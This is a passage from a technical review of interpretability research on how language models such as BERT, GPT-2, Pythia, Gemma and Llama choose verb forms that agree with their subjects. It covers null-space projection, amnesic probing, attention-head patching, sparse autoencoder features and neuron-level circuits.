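It is more informative to find components using one kind of sentence and then test them on the other. Yao and colleagues did this in Pythia-1b, a transformer with 16 layers. Using sentences like "The key to the cabinet", they found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Its necessity was 78% and its sufficiency 83% on these sentences, compared with 67% and 78% on sentences with no intervening noun. Most of the effect therefore passes through the same components in both cases, which counts against two wholly separate mechanisms. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, and activations from the simplest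 sentences had only a weak effect when the researchers patched them into other constructions.

### Why the attention heads seemed not to matter

Finlayson and colleagues patched attention heads in GPT-2 Small to test whether attention copies the subject's number to the verb's position. If it does, patching the right head should change the verb. They found no consistent pattern. Positive and negative effects were about equally common in most constructions, and their sum was usually close to zero. They suggest that these effects may be noise.

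The result depends on what they patched. Their head intervention, adopted from Vig and colleagues, replaces the attention weights but not the information that the head copies. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.80 in "The mother behind the cars" and 0.79 in "The mothers behind the cars". Patching the second sentence's weights into the first changes almost nothing, because the head still copies singular number from *mother*. A head could therefore carry all the information about number and show no effect in this test.

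Finlayson and colleagues also removed each head's contribution entirely by setting it to zero, which gave more consistent results. One head in layer 0 mattered in every construction. Heads in the top layers also helped agreement as a group, except in sentences with adverbs, but no single one stood out.

The layer-0 head always focused on the second word of the prompt, and a head in layer 2 focused on the fifth. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that attention in the lower layers may depend on word position rather than sentence structure. Such attention would suit a rule like "agree with the first noun". But in these templates the second word is always the first noun, and the fifth is often the second noun, so the heads could instead be responding to nouns regardless of position.

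Ferrando and Costa-jussà later patched the output of each attention head in Gemma 2B, including the information the head copies, and found a head that writes the subject's number at the position before the verb.

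## 2021 to 2023: editing clause boundaries and subject number in BERT

If a network spreads a noun's number over hundreds of neurons, patching them one at a time will change very little. From 2020 on, several groups of researchers instead edited directions in activation space, where a single edit can change a property spread across many neurons. Most of this work used BERT, which predicts hidden words. BERT-base, the standard version, has 12 layers and keeps a vector of 768 values for each word position.

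The edits showed that BERT's choice between *is* and *are* depends partly on whether its vectors mark the verb as inside or outside a relative clause. They also showed roughly when the subject's number reaches the verb's position. They are less informative about how much other cues contribute.

### Finding the directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for finding such directions, called iterative null-space projection. For grammatical number it works like this:

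1. Collect the model's vectors for many singular and plural nouns, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are a direction $w$.
2. Remove this direction from every vector $h$.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common number.

The removal in step 2 is a subtraction:

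$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

Here $w^\top h$ is the classifier's score, which could be, for example, positive for plural and negative for singular. Suppose a vector has only two entries, $h = (2, 1)$, and the direction is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the classifier labels the noun plural. Subtracting $2w$ from $h$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. The vectors with a score of 0 make up the classifier's null space, which gives the method its name.

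One round is rarely enough, because a network can encode the same property along several directions. The directions from successive rounds are at right angles to one another and together span the subspace for that property. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender associations from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network could still recover them with 85.0% accuracy. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the later layers of a transformer, which are nonlinear, may still use what remains.

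### Erasing a property and flipping it

Once the subspace is known, an experimenter can erase the property and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this to BERT with several grammatical properties in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). One control removed the same number of random directions, since any damage to the vectors might hurt the predictions. The other gave the model the erased labels back and retrained its output stage, to check that losing those labels explained the worse predictions.

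When BERT's input included the word it had to output, its accuracy was 94.1%. Erasing broad word classes such as noun and verb from the last layer lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information from the last layer did not lower BERT's accuracy. When the word was hidden and phrase boundaries were erased from earlier layers, erasing them from the middle layers had the largest effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in its last.

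Erasing can also do a lot of unintended damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments. In two of them, removing random directions impaired BERT's performance more than removing the grammatical ones. For example, erasing each word's grammatical role cut accuracy to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7%. The method removed hundreds of directions because there were 41 roles to erase. A simpler method, which removes one direction per role based on the average vector for that role, left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for its random control. Grammatical number has only two values, so experiments on it need far fewer removals.

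Flipping changes the value of a property instead of deleting it. In the example above, subtracting $2w$ twice gives (−0.4, −2.2), which has a score of −2, so the plural noun is classified as singular. Flipping allows a sharper prediction than deletion, because a model with the opposite number should choose the wrong verb, while a model that has lost the subject's number should guess.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared flipping and erasing subject number in BERT in tests of subject-verb agreement, using the same classifiers for both. They trained separate probes to check the results, and scored how completely each edit had achieved its aim on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last layer, flipping scored 1.0 and erasing 0.33, although the two did similar amounts of damage to another property, the number of the attractor. One reason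 may be that swapping *boy* for *boys* flips a subject's number, but no English noun would leave the subject without a number. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear flips, so if a linear flip has little effect in those layers, the edit may be incomplete.

### Moving the verb into the relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) ran essentially the test described in the first section, changing what BERT had stored about a clause but leaving the nouns alone. One of their sentences is "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb comes after the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with *skater*. If BERT treated the position as part of the clause, we would expect it to make the verb agree with *officers* instead.

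To find the directions for "inside a relative clause", they generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, along with matching sentences that had none. For example, *book* is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", though its position is nearly the same. Matching the sentences this way made it hard for a classifier to succeed by learning particular words or positions. All the verbs were past-tense forms like *liked*, which don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode agreement itself.

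Eight rounds of null-space projection gave a subspace with eight directions, $w_1$ to $w_8$. For a vector $h$, let $\lambda_j = w_j^\top h$ be its score on direction $j$, positive for inside, and let $h_N$ be the part of $h$ outside the subspace. The two edits are then

$$h_{\text{inside}} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} |\lambda_j|\,w_j \qquad\qquad h_{\text{outside}} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} |\lambda_j|\,w_j$$

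The researchers set $\alpha$ to 4. If the vector's score on some direction is −0.5, the inside edit changes it to +2, which moves the vector across the boundary. The outside edit changes it to −2, which moves the vector further from the boundary on the same side.

They edited only the position of the missing verb, in one layer at a time, and then let the remaining layers run as usual. The test sentences came mostly from Marvin and Linzen's set, with 1,750 sentences per construction, and the verb was always *is* or *are*. The measure was the share of probability that went to the wrong verb:

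$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb}) + P(\text{right verb})}$$

In sentences with an attractor, the probability of error was about 8% before any edit. The inside edit raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest rise at layer 7. The outside edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. But BERT already encoded the verb's position correctly in most of these sentences, so the outside edit had little to correct. In the sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the outside edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points. With the best settings, it corrected BERT's preference in up to 30% of them.

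The control results were as expected. When both nouns had the same number, as in "The officers that love the skaters ___ nice", changing whether the verb seemed to be inside the clause made no significant difference. The edits also had no significant effect in sentences without a relative clause. Editing ten random subspaces of the same size produced only very small changes, which did not fit the predictions.

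In one of these control sentences, "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", the verb is inside an embedded clause that is not a relative clause. If the eight directions represented clause boundaries in general, the edit should cause the verb to be treated as outside that clause, so that it agrees with *bankers*. The edit had no such effect, which suggests that these directions apply only to relative clauses.

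Even among relative clauses, BERT seems to encode the boundary somewhat differently from one type to another. Directions learned from one type also changed the verb in sentences with another, but the effects were smaller. Clauses like "that the employee welcomed" and "welcomed by the employee" evidently share only part of their encoding. The rule hypothesis predicts some sharing but has more difficulty explaining the parts specific to each type, although a single mechanism could read several slightly different boundary markers.

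### Readable in every layer, used in a few

In every layer above the initial word vectors, a probe could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause. But the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. High probe accuracy in a layer was therefore not enough to show that BERT used the boundary there.

Larger and smaller versions of BERT mostly showed the same pattern. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the edits worked in layers 12 to 17. Three smaller models, with four or eight layers, each had one or two layers where the inside edit raised the error more than random edits did, but the smallest model, with two layers, had none.

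The lack of an effect in other layers is weaker evidence than the effect in the middle layers. After an early edit, BERT may recompute the correct boundary from the surrounding words. It may also encode the boundary nonlinearly in the layers that showed no effect, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results.

These edits show that BERT does not choose the verb by noun order alone. The nouns and their order stayed the same, so a rule based only on that order would have produced the same verb. BERT uses clause structure to some extent, and Millière counts studies like this one as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features.

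But even the strongest edit left the probability of error at about 22%, so the correct verb usually remained more probable. Perhaps the clause boundary is only one of several signals, and another, such as the first noun, still favours the singular. Or the edit may have been too weak, since it changed only eight directions at a single position and left information about the clause intact in the other words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also distinguished only between positions inside and outside a clause, so it didn't cover clauses nested within other clauses.

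A different construction gives some independent support. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the verb can be *was*, with *the dog* as its subject, or *were*, with *the boy and the dog* as its subject. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) trained probes to predict how the words group together, then changed BERT's vectors until a probe predicted one of the two groupings. This shifted BERT's probabilities toward the verb form that fits that grouping. Nonlinear probes sometimes worked better than linear ones, which is another hint that purely linear edits miss part of what BERT stores about structure.

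### Following the number from the noun to the verb

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model must identify the subject and use its number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) erased number from BERT at either the subject or the masked verb, one layer at a time, and measured agreement on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

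| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Up to layer 6, BERT depends heavily on the grammatical number stored at the subject. By layer 9 it no longer depends on the number there, and from layer 10 it depends heavily on the number at the verb's position. Removing the same quantity of random directions had almost no effect outside layer 0, so general damage to the model can't explain the pattern.

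Because the verb is masked, its position starts with no information about number. A probe detects more of this information in higher layers, and nearly all of it by the middle layers. Erasing it in layer 7 or 8 still doesn't harm agreement, probably because later layers can retrieve it again.

Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently at nouns and at verbs. Erasing directions learned from nouns had little effect at the hidden verb, and erasing directions learned from verbs had little effect at the subject. BERT must therefore change how number is encoded when it copies it from one position to the other, somewhat like the change that Giulianelli and colleagues saw in an LSTM just after the subject.

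Next, the researchers blocked attention to the subject. Doing so in a single layer made almost no difference. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject over several layers, and by up to 40 when they stopped every position from attending to it. Much of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words. The toy transformer in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* usually depended on a single link, but in its training sentences the subject was the only cue to its own number.

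Such detours are compatible with a rule, as long as they all carry the number of the same noun. The large drop suggests that the noun is the main source, and that words like *a* or *these* can't replace it. But most sentences in the Wikipedia set have no attractor, so these results are weak evidence of how BERT picks the right noun when there are two. Blocking attention over several layers also impaired agreement more when the subject was close to the verb. This resembles the two profiles that Finlayson and colleagues found for adjacent and separated subjects in GPT-2, although Lasri and colleagues point to a simpler cause, that many attention heads attend mainly to neighbouring words.

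The results of the clause edits and the number edits are consistent with BERT using the clause boundary to select a noun and then copying that noun's number to the verb's position. Editing whether the verb seems to be inside a relative clause affects agreement in layers 5 to 8, while the subject's number is still moving to that position. Once the number has arrived, editing the boundary has no effect, even though a probe can still detect the boundary. However, this account is inferred from two separate experiments on different sentences, and neither changed the boundary and then tracked which noun's number arrived.

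### Flipping the subject's number

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got much larger effects by flipping number instead of erasing it. They trained their classifiers on 4,000 vectors from the positions of singular and plural subjects, which gave them up to eight directions $b_j$. Their edit was

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j\,b_j$$

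where $\lambda_j$ is the vector's score on direction $b_j$ and $k$ is the number of directions. With $\alpha = 1$ the edit erases number, and with $\alpha = 2$ it produces a mirror image. The strongest effects came with $\alpha = 5$ and $k = 8$, which turns a score of 1 into −4.

All the test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". The first three rows of the table cover all of them.

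| Edit | Correct verbs |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Every position, layer 8 | 15.4% |
| Subject only, layer 8 | 57.5% |
| Subject only, layers 0 to 6, when only the subject shows its number | near 0% |
| Verb's position, layer 12, with directions learned there | 7.6% |

An accuracy of 15.4% is far below chance, so the edit had reversed the subject's number in BERT rather than just erasing it. Twenty-five other BERT models, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results. The edit also seems to have changed little besides number. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, whereas flipping eight random directions increased BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8.

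Hao and Linzen conclude that this linear encoding fully determines the verb, and contrast their result with the smaller effects in Ravfogel and colleagues' study. However, Hao and Linzen changed the number itself, while Ravfogel and colleagues changed a clue to which noun's number is relevant. That clue could play a small part in the process even if the number is decisive.

Editing every position also can't distinguish a model that follows the structure from one that takes a vote among the nouns, because the edit flips the attractor along with the subject. In the first section's toy example, flipping both nouns takes the voting model from +0.8 to −0.8, exactly like the model that follows the structure. That example also showed that flipping the subject alone can't distinguish the two. With $\alpha = 5$, the edited subject has four times its usual strength, which could mask any influence the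 attractor normally has.

In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject had no effect at any position. Directions learned at the verb's position did work in these layers, as expected from the separate encodings Lasri and colleagues found. Canby and colleagues got a similar result on Wikipedia sentences, so the effect isn't limited to sentences built from templates. BERT originally chose the right verb in 98.6% of the Wikipedia sentences, but flipping number at the verb's position in the last layer made nearly all its choices wrong at most settings.

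More recent models also have such directions. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction in late layers of six models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Flipping it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered P(*is*) from 0.51 to 0.01. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that plural features steer the verb more strongly than singular ones, so singular and plural may not be exact opposites.

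The rule hypothesis requires a shared direction at the verb's position, because a single mechanism should produce its output in one form. But a vote could produce its output in the same form. By that stage the model has already selected between the nouns, so an edit there shows how the model stores the result but very little about how it computed it.

### When a sentence shows the number twice

Hao and Linzen's most informative comparison is between sentences with one cue to the subject's number and sentences with two. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only *author* shows that the subject is singular. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", *admires* shows it too, because the author is also the subject of the relative clause.

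When *author* was the only cue, flipping its number in any layer from 0 to 6 made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time. When *admires* also marked the number, flipping it in *author* alone or in both words had no effect. Hao and Linzen take this to mean that BERT spreads the number over further positions when a sentence repeats it. In layer 8, flipping every position had a much larger effect than flipping only the subject, which supports their interpretation.

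Flipping both words may also have failed because the directions came from subjects, which are nouns, and BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. The edit might have left the number of *admires* largely intact, so BERT could still have used it to get the right answer. Repeating the experiment with directions learned from verbs would show whether the number had spread beyond the two words in the early layers.

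On either explanation, BERT can get the main verb right after the subject's own number has been reversed. A mechanism that only found the subject and copied its number would fail here. BERT apparently also uses *admires*, which favours the cue hypothesis, though less than it might seem to. *Admires* agrees with *author*, so both cues indicate the number of the same noun, and it is sensible to combine them. An attractor is a very different kind of cue, because it has its own number, which should not affect the verb. Testing BERT on a sentence with conflicting cues, such as "The author that admire the teachers ___ happy", would show how much weight it gives to each cue when its vectors are unedited.

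## 2024 to 2026: tracing number from subject to verb through heads, features and neurons

Finlayson and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the verb, but this didn't show how the neurons work together. From 2024 on, researchers tried to trace the subject's number through the whole network. They looked for the components that perform each step Yao and colleagues list: detecting the number, carrying it to the position before the verb, and making the matching verb form more likely.

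Carrying the number raises a further problem, because "The key to the cabinets" has two nouns and only the number of *key* should arrive. What an attention head writes at the last position is a weighted sum over the words so far:

$$o = \sum_k A_k\,v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the information the head copies from word $k$, and $A_k$ is the attention it pays to that word. Suppose $v_k$ is +1 for a singular noun, −1 for a plural one and 0 for other words, and the head gives *key* a weight of 0.7 and *cabinets* a weight of 0.1. The output is 0.6, which favours *is*. Changing *key* to *keys* makes the output −0.8, which favours *are*. The head gets both right because it gives the first noun more weight than the second. A circuit that implements a rule must therefore include whatever sets the weights. Otherwise, it explains only how number moves from a noun the head already attends to.

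### A head that works in English and Spanish

The Gemma 2B study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used sentences with a relative clause after the subject, such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched activity from the version with *executive* into the version with *executives* and measured how much the score of *has* rose relative to *have*. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect at the last position. The direction of greatest variation in this head's output cleanly separates singular from plural subjects.

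A single neuron in the same layer, number 2069, reads this signal and does much of the work of choosing the verb form. Gemma's neurons multiply two readings of the input vector $x$:

$$n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

The second factor can be positive or negative, so one neuron can promote either plural or singular verbs. Neuron 2069 is positive after a plural subject, which raises the scores of *are* and *were*, and negative after a singular subject, which raises those of *is*, *has* and *was*. Several neurons in later layers also respond to the head's output.

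The researchers then built Spanish sentences of the same kind and found the same head and largely the same neurons. One addition was a neuron in layer 17 that fires only after plural subjects and raises plural verb forms in several languages other than English. To test whether the two languages share the signal itself, they took the direction $u$ from the English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones:

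$$o' = o \pm \alpha\,u$$

Adding it made the model prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the ten most probable next words had included the singular forms *era*, *es* and *fue*. After the edit they included the plural forms *son* and *eran*, while words like *de*, *en* and *se* stayed on the list. The edit therefore changed number without doing much else. (*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends such comparisons to languages like Swedish, whose present-tense verbs don't mark person.)

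Gemma 7B has a head with a similar role in layer 22, and Gemma 2 2B has one in layer 19. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely flipped the Spanish verb after plural subjects but was less effective after singular ones.

This is good evidence for how the number moves through the model and affects the verb, but much weaker evidence that the head identifies the subject. The head in layer 13 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, and patching showed that *that* and *embarrassed* already carry the subject's number in the middle layers. The head may only collect number that earlier layers have copied to those words. If so, the model chose between the nouns earlier, or didn't make the choice in any one place.

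Head 4 in layer 17 is a better candidate, because it attends mainly to the subject noun and also promotes the correct verb. But the subject is the first noun in all these sentences, so the head could be attending to first nouns rather than subjects. A sentence beginning "The bankers knew the officer" would distinguish these explanations, since the next verb agrees with *officer*. The steering experiment can't distinguish them, because it supplies the number after the head has attended to the noun.

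### Swapping a single direction

The English sentences came from a benchmark, *CausalGym*, in which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) asked how well different methods find directions that control a model's grammar. One of its 29 tasks pairs "The author near the senators" with "The authors near the senators". The intervention replaces the first sentence's value along one direction $a$ with the second sentence's value and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

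$$f^* = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Here $f(b)$ is the vector from the original sentence and $f(s)$ is the vector from the other one. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the *author* vector is (2, 1) and the *authors* vector is (1, −2), so their scores along the direction are 2 and −1. The intervention subtracts 3 times the direction from the *author* vector, giving (0.2, −1.4), which also scores −1. This swap uses a value that the model produced for a real sentence, whereas Hao and Linzen's flip made the edited number several times stronger than usual.

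Arora and colleagues measured the effect as a log odds-ratio. If *is* is 10 times as probable as *are* before the swap, and *are* is 5 times as probable as *is* after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 50, and the log odds-ratio is about 3.9. They trained a separate direction for each part of the sentence in each layer, using 400 pairs, and tested it on 100 others. Then they took the most effective position in each layer. They reasoned that information about number must be somewhere in every layer to reach the output, so these positions trace its path.

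The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for Pythia-1b, one of nine models tested. Distributed alignment search adjusts the direction until swapping along it produces the other sentence's verb.

| Source of the direction | Log odds-ratio | After subtracting a control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two average vectors | 3.17 | 3.09 |
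| Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Alignment search's log odds-ratio of 10.74 means that it changed the odds by a factor of about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. But it could also make the model produce the correct continuations in the control task, which were the arbitrary words *dog* and *give*. After the researchers subtracted this control-task effect, alignment search had no advantage over the probe. It also had an effect in an untrained model. A direction that flips the verb is therefore weak evidence of a natural mechanism if the search for it optimised exactly that result.

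This objection applies less to the Gemma direction, because the search for it did not use the verb. It was the direction along which one head's output varied most. Directions found this way are fairly weak in the table, where they come from vectors that carry many kinds of information. They probably work better for a head whose output varies mainly with number.

In other tasks, information took several steps to reach the output. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", *no* allows the word *any* to come next. Pythia-1b moves this information first to *that*, then to *has*, and then to *landed*. Gemma also passes the subject's number through *that*, which may be part of a general pattern of moving information in stages. Again, though, the agreement pairs change the subject but not the attractor, so the swaps trace where the subject's number goes without showing how the model kept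 the attractor's number from affecting the verb.

### From "Alice" to harder sentences

If agreement has a small common core, researchers should be able to find that core in easy sentences and add a few parts for harder ones. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, tried this with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Africa ranked the heads by their effect on the verb, kept those that improved accuracy, and replaced the activity of all the others with activity from randomly chosen prompts. For each harder setting, Africa started again from the basic circuit and added heads.

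| Setting | Example | Heads added | Total heads | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Alice *walks* | – | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Pronoun | She *walks* | 10 | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Plural | Alice and Bob *walk* | 11 | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation | Alice does not *walk* | 17 | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Past tense | Alice *walked* | 43 | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Opening word | Surprisingly, Alice *walks* | 70 | 82 | 78% | 91% |
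| Irregular verb | Alice *eats* | 85 | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All combined | – | 113 | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The small circuit's success in the basic setting does not show that it tracks the subject's number. Every subject in that setting is singular, so a circuit that always favours *walks* over *walk* would pass. The expanded circuit performs close to chance with plural subjects. Africa suggests that plural agreement may depend on many components, including the feed-forward networks, but warns against concluding much from the failures, because a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that help only in combination.

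The larger circuits are also hard to interpret because the search added 85 heads for *eat*, even though *eat* is irregular only in the past tense and "Alice eats" needs the same ending as "Alice walks". So the number of heads probably depends more on the search and the particular verbs than on how hard the grammar is. Some settings also don't test agreement with the subject, because English past-tense verbs like *walked* have one form for all subjects, and the verb after *does not* is always *walk*.

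Five heads, three in layer 11 and two in layer 0, contributed in every setting, and accuracy dropped sharply without them. They could be a common core for agreement, but they also matter where the main verb doesn't agree with anything, so they may help to predict verbs in general. None of the example prompts contains a noun outside the subject, so the circuit was never tested on distinguishing a subject from an attractor.

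### Sparse autoencoder features

A head or a neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to say what it contributes to agreement. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations down into simpler parts, called features. They rewrite a vector $x$ as a sum:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error that remains. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. On the word *keys*, for example, one feature might respond to plural nouns and another to things made of metal. Researchers label a feature after training by looking at the words that activate it and the predictions it changes, whereas with a probe they have to decide in advance what to look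 for.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders throughout the six-layer Pythia-70M, using 64 times as many features as the vectors have entries. The leftover part $\varepsilon$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in the vectors, and they kept it in their circuits as separate "error" components. Machine-learning researchers rated how easy the components were to interpret on a scale from 0 to 100. Features from an agreement circuit averaged 62.3, and neurons averaged 30.2. The raters often described a feature by topic and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns".

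### Circuits for clauses and phrases in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits in four of the constructions from the 2021 study, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. They estimated the effect of patching each feature and kept those above a threshold. To see how much of the model's behaviour a circuit $C$ preserves, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

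$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average gap between the two verb forms, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ means that every component is at its average. If the gap is 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything averaged and 1.6 with only the circuit working normally, then faithfulness is 1.4/2.8, or 50%.

Averaged over the four constructions, fewer than 100 features and error components preserved most of the behaviour, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few components of the feature circuits eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb. These measurements start at layer 2, because earlier layers mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words. Removing the error components from the vectors that pass from layer to layer also disrupted the model badly,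 so part of the mechanism remains unlabelled.

Marks and colleagues examined one circuit in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". The circuit has 86 components and two pathways. In one, features detect the number of *athlete* and generally promote matching verb forms. In the other, features at the start of the clause help attention move that number to the clause's last word, *like*, where the model predicts *does*. But the circuit has a faithfulness of only 21%, and it leaves out most of what the model does in these sentences. The researchers had set a high threshold to keep the number of features small enough to label by hand.

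The circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", looks very similar. The two share over 85% of their features, including many that respond to both the start of a clause and the start of a phrase. This favours the rule hypothesis over the hypothesis that the model learns each construction separately. The circuits for "The parents are" and "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb directly follows its subject, overlap less with these two. As with GPT-2's two profiles, the smaller overlap alone doesn't imply a different rule, because the subject's number is already present at the position where the model predicts the verb.

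The features that detect the start of a clause look like a first step towards finding the subject, but it is unclear whether they are, since the method has trouble detecting features that track only structure. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 at *that* in every sentence, whether the subject is singular or plural. Patching it from one sentence to the other replaces 5 with 5 and has no effect, so the search leaves it out. The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the omission either, because it sets the feature to its average at that word position, which is also 5, and the feature keeps working as usual.

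The clause features in the circuit must therefore respond somewhat differently after singular and plural subjects. They may represent something like "a clause that follows a plural noun" and so help carry the number. The model could also have features that identify the verb's subject but do not appear in the circuit.

The search has a similar gap for cues. Features that promote plural verbs after any plural noun should also respond to *managers* and wrongly favour *do*, but the search can't detect this because *managers* is plural in both sentences of every pair.

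### Two hundred neurons in Llama

The figure of 1,500 neurons, which made single neurons look like a poor way to describe agreement, was largely due to what earlier work had counted as a neuron (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). A feed-forward network computes the activity of its neurons and then mixes them to produce an output vector. Earlier comparisons used the entries of that vector, each of which combines many neurons. Using the neurons' activity before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

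The other improvement was a better way to choose neurons. Patching every neuron separately would take one run of the model per neuron, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect of } n \approx (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}$$

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for all neurons at once, but it can be very inaccurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a more stable quantity by treating some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants. On a task about who receives an object, this raised the correlation between the estimated effects and those of real patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. On the agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, RelP did about as well as the slower method that Marks and colleagues used.

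With both changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on the same four constructions, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per construction and tested them on 40 others. Circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were also much smaller when the researchers used neuron activity instead of outputs.

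The two hundred neurons are only part of the mechanism. The test ablated only neurons, so all the attention heads kept working and could still carry number between words. The connections between neurons are also complex. When the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

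To see what such neurons respond to, they examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". The important neurons at *secretaries* and *near* are mostly in the middle layers and encode a noun's number. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 is active for plural nouns in several languages and is important at both words. The most important neurons at *cars* are in the last few layers and encode the number of the upcoming verb. One of them responds before forms of *be* in several languages. One would expect these steps from the Gemma study, though here they were found in a different model and at a finer scale.

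Neuron 12056 in layer 19, which has the largest effect of any neuron at *secretaries*, comes closer to detecting subjects. It responds to plural subjects in English, such as *they* and "The most common types", and Arora and colleagues suggest that it may be sensitive to definiteness and other signs that a phrase is a subject. If so, it encodes both number and evidence of the noun's role. But those signs could be surface cues, since *they* can only be a subject and a phrase that begins with a capitalised *The* usually is one. It would help to know whether the neuron is also active for the same plural noun after *near*, where the noun is not the subject.

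A bigger obstacle is that the method treats attention weights as constants. In the example at the start of this section, it gives credit only for changes in $v_k$, not for changes in the weights $A_k$. A neuron that made the head attend to *secretaries* instead of *cars* would get no credit for doing so, however important it was. Arora and colleagues also ran a version of their search that needs only one sentence instead of a pair, so a neuron can score highly even if it is equally active for singular and plural subjects. This removes one of the limitations of Marks and colleagues' approach, but it still holds the attention weights fixed.

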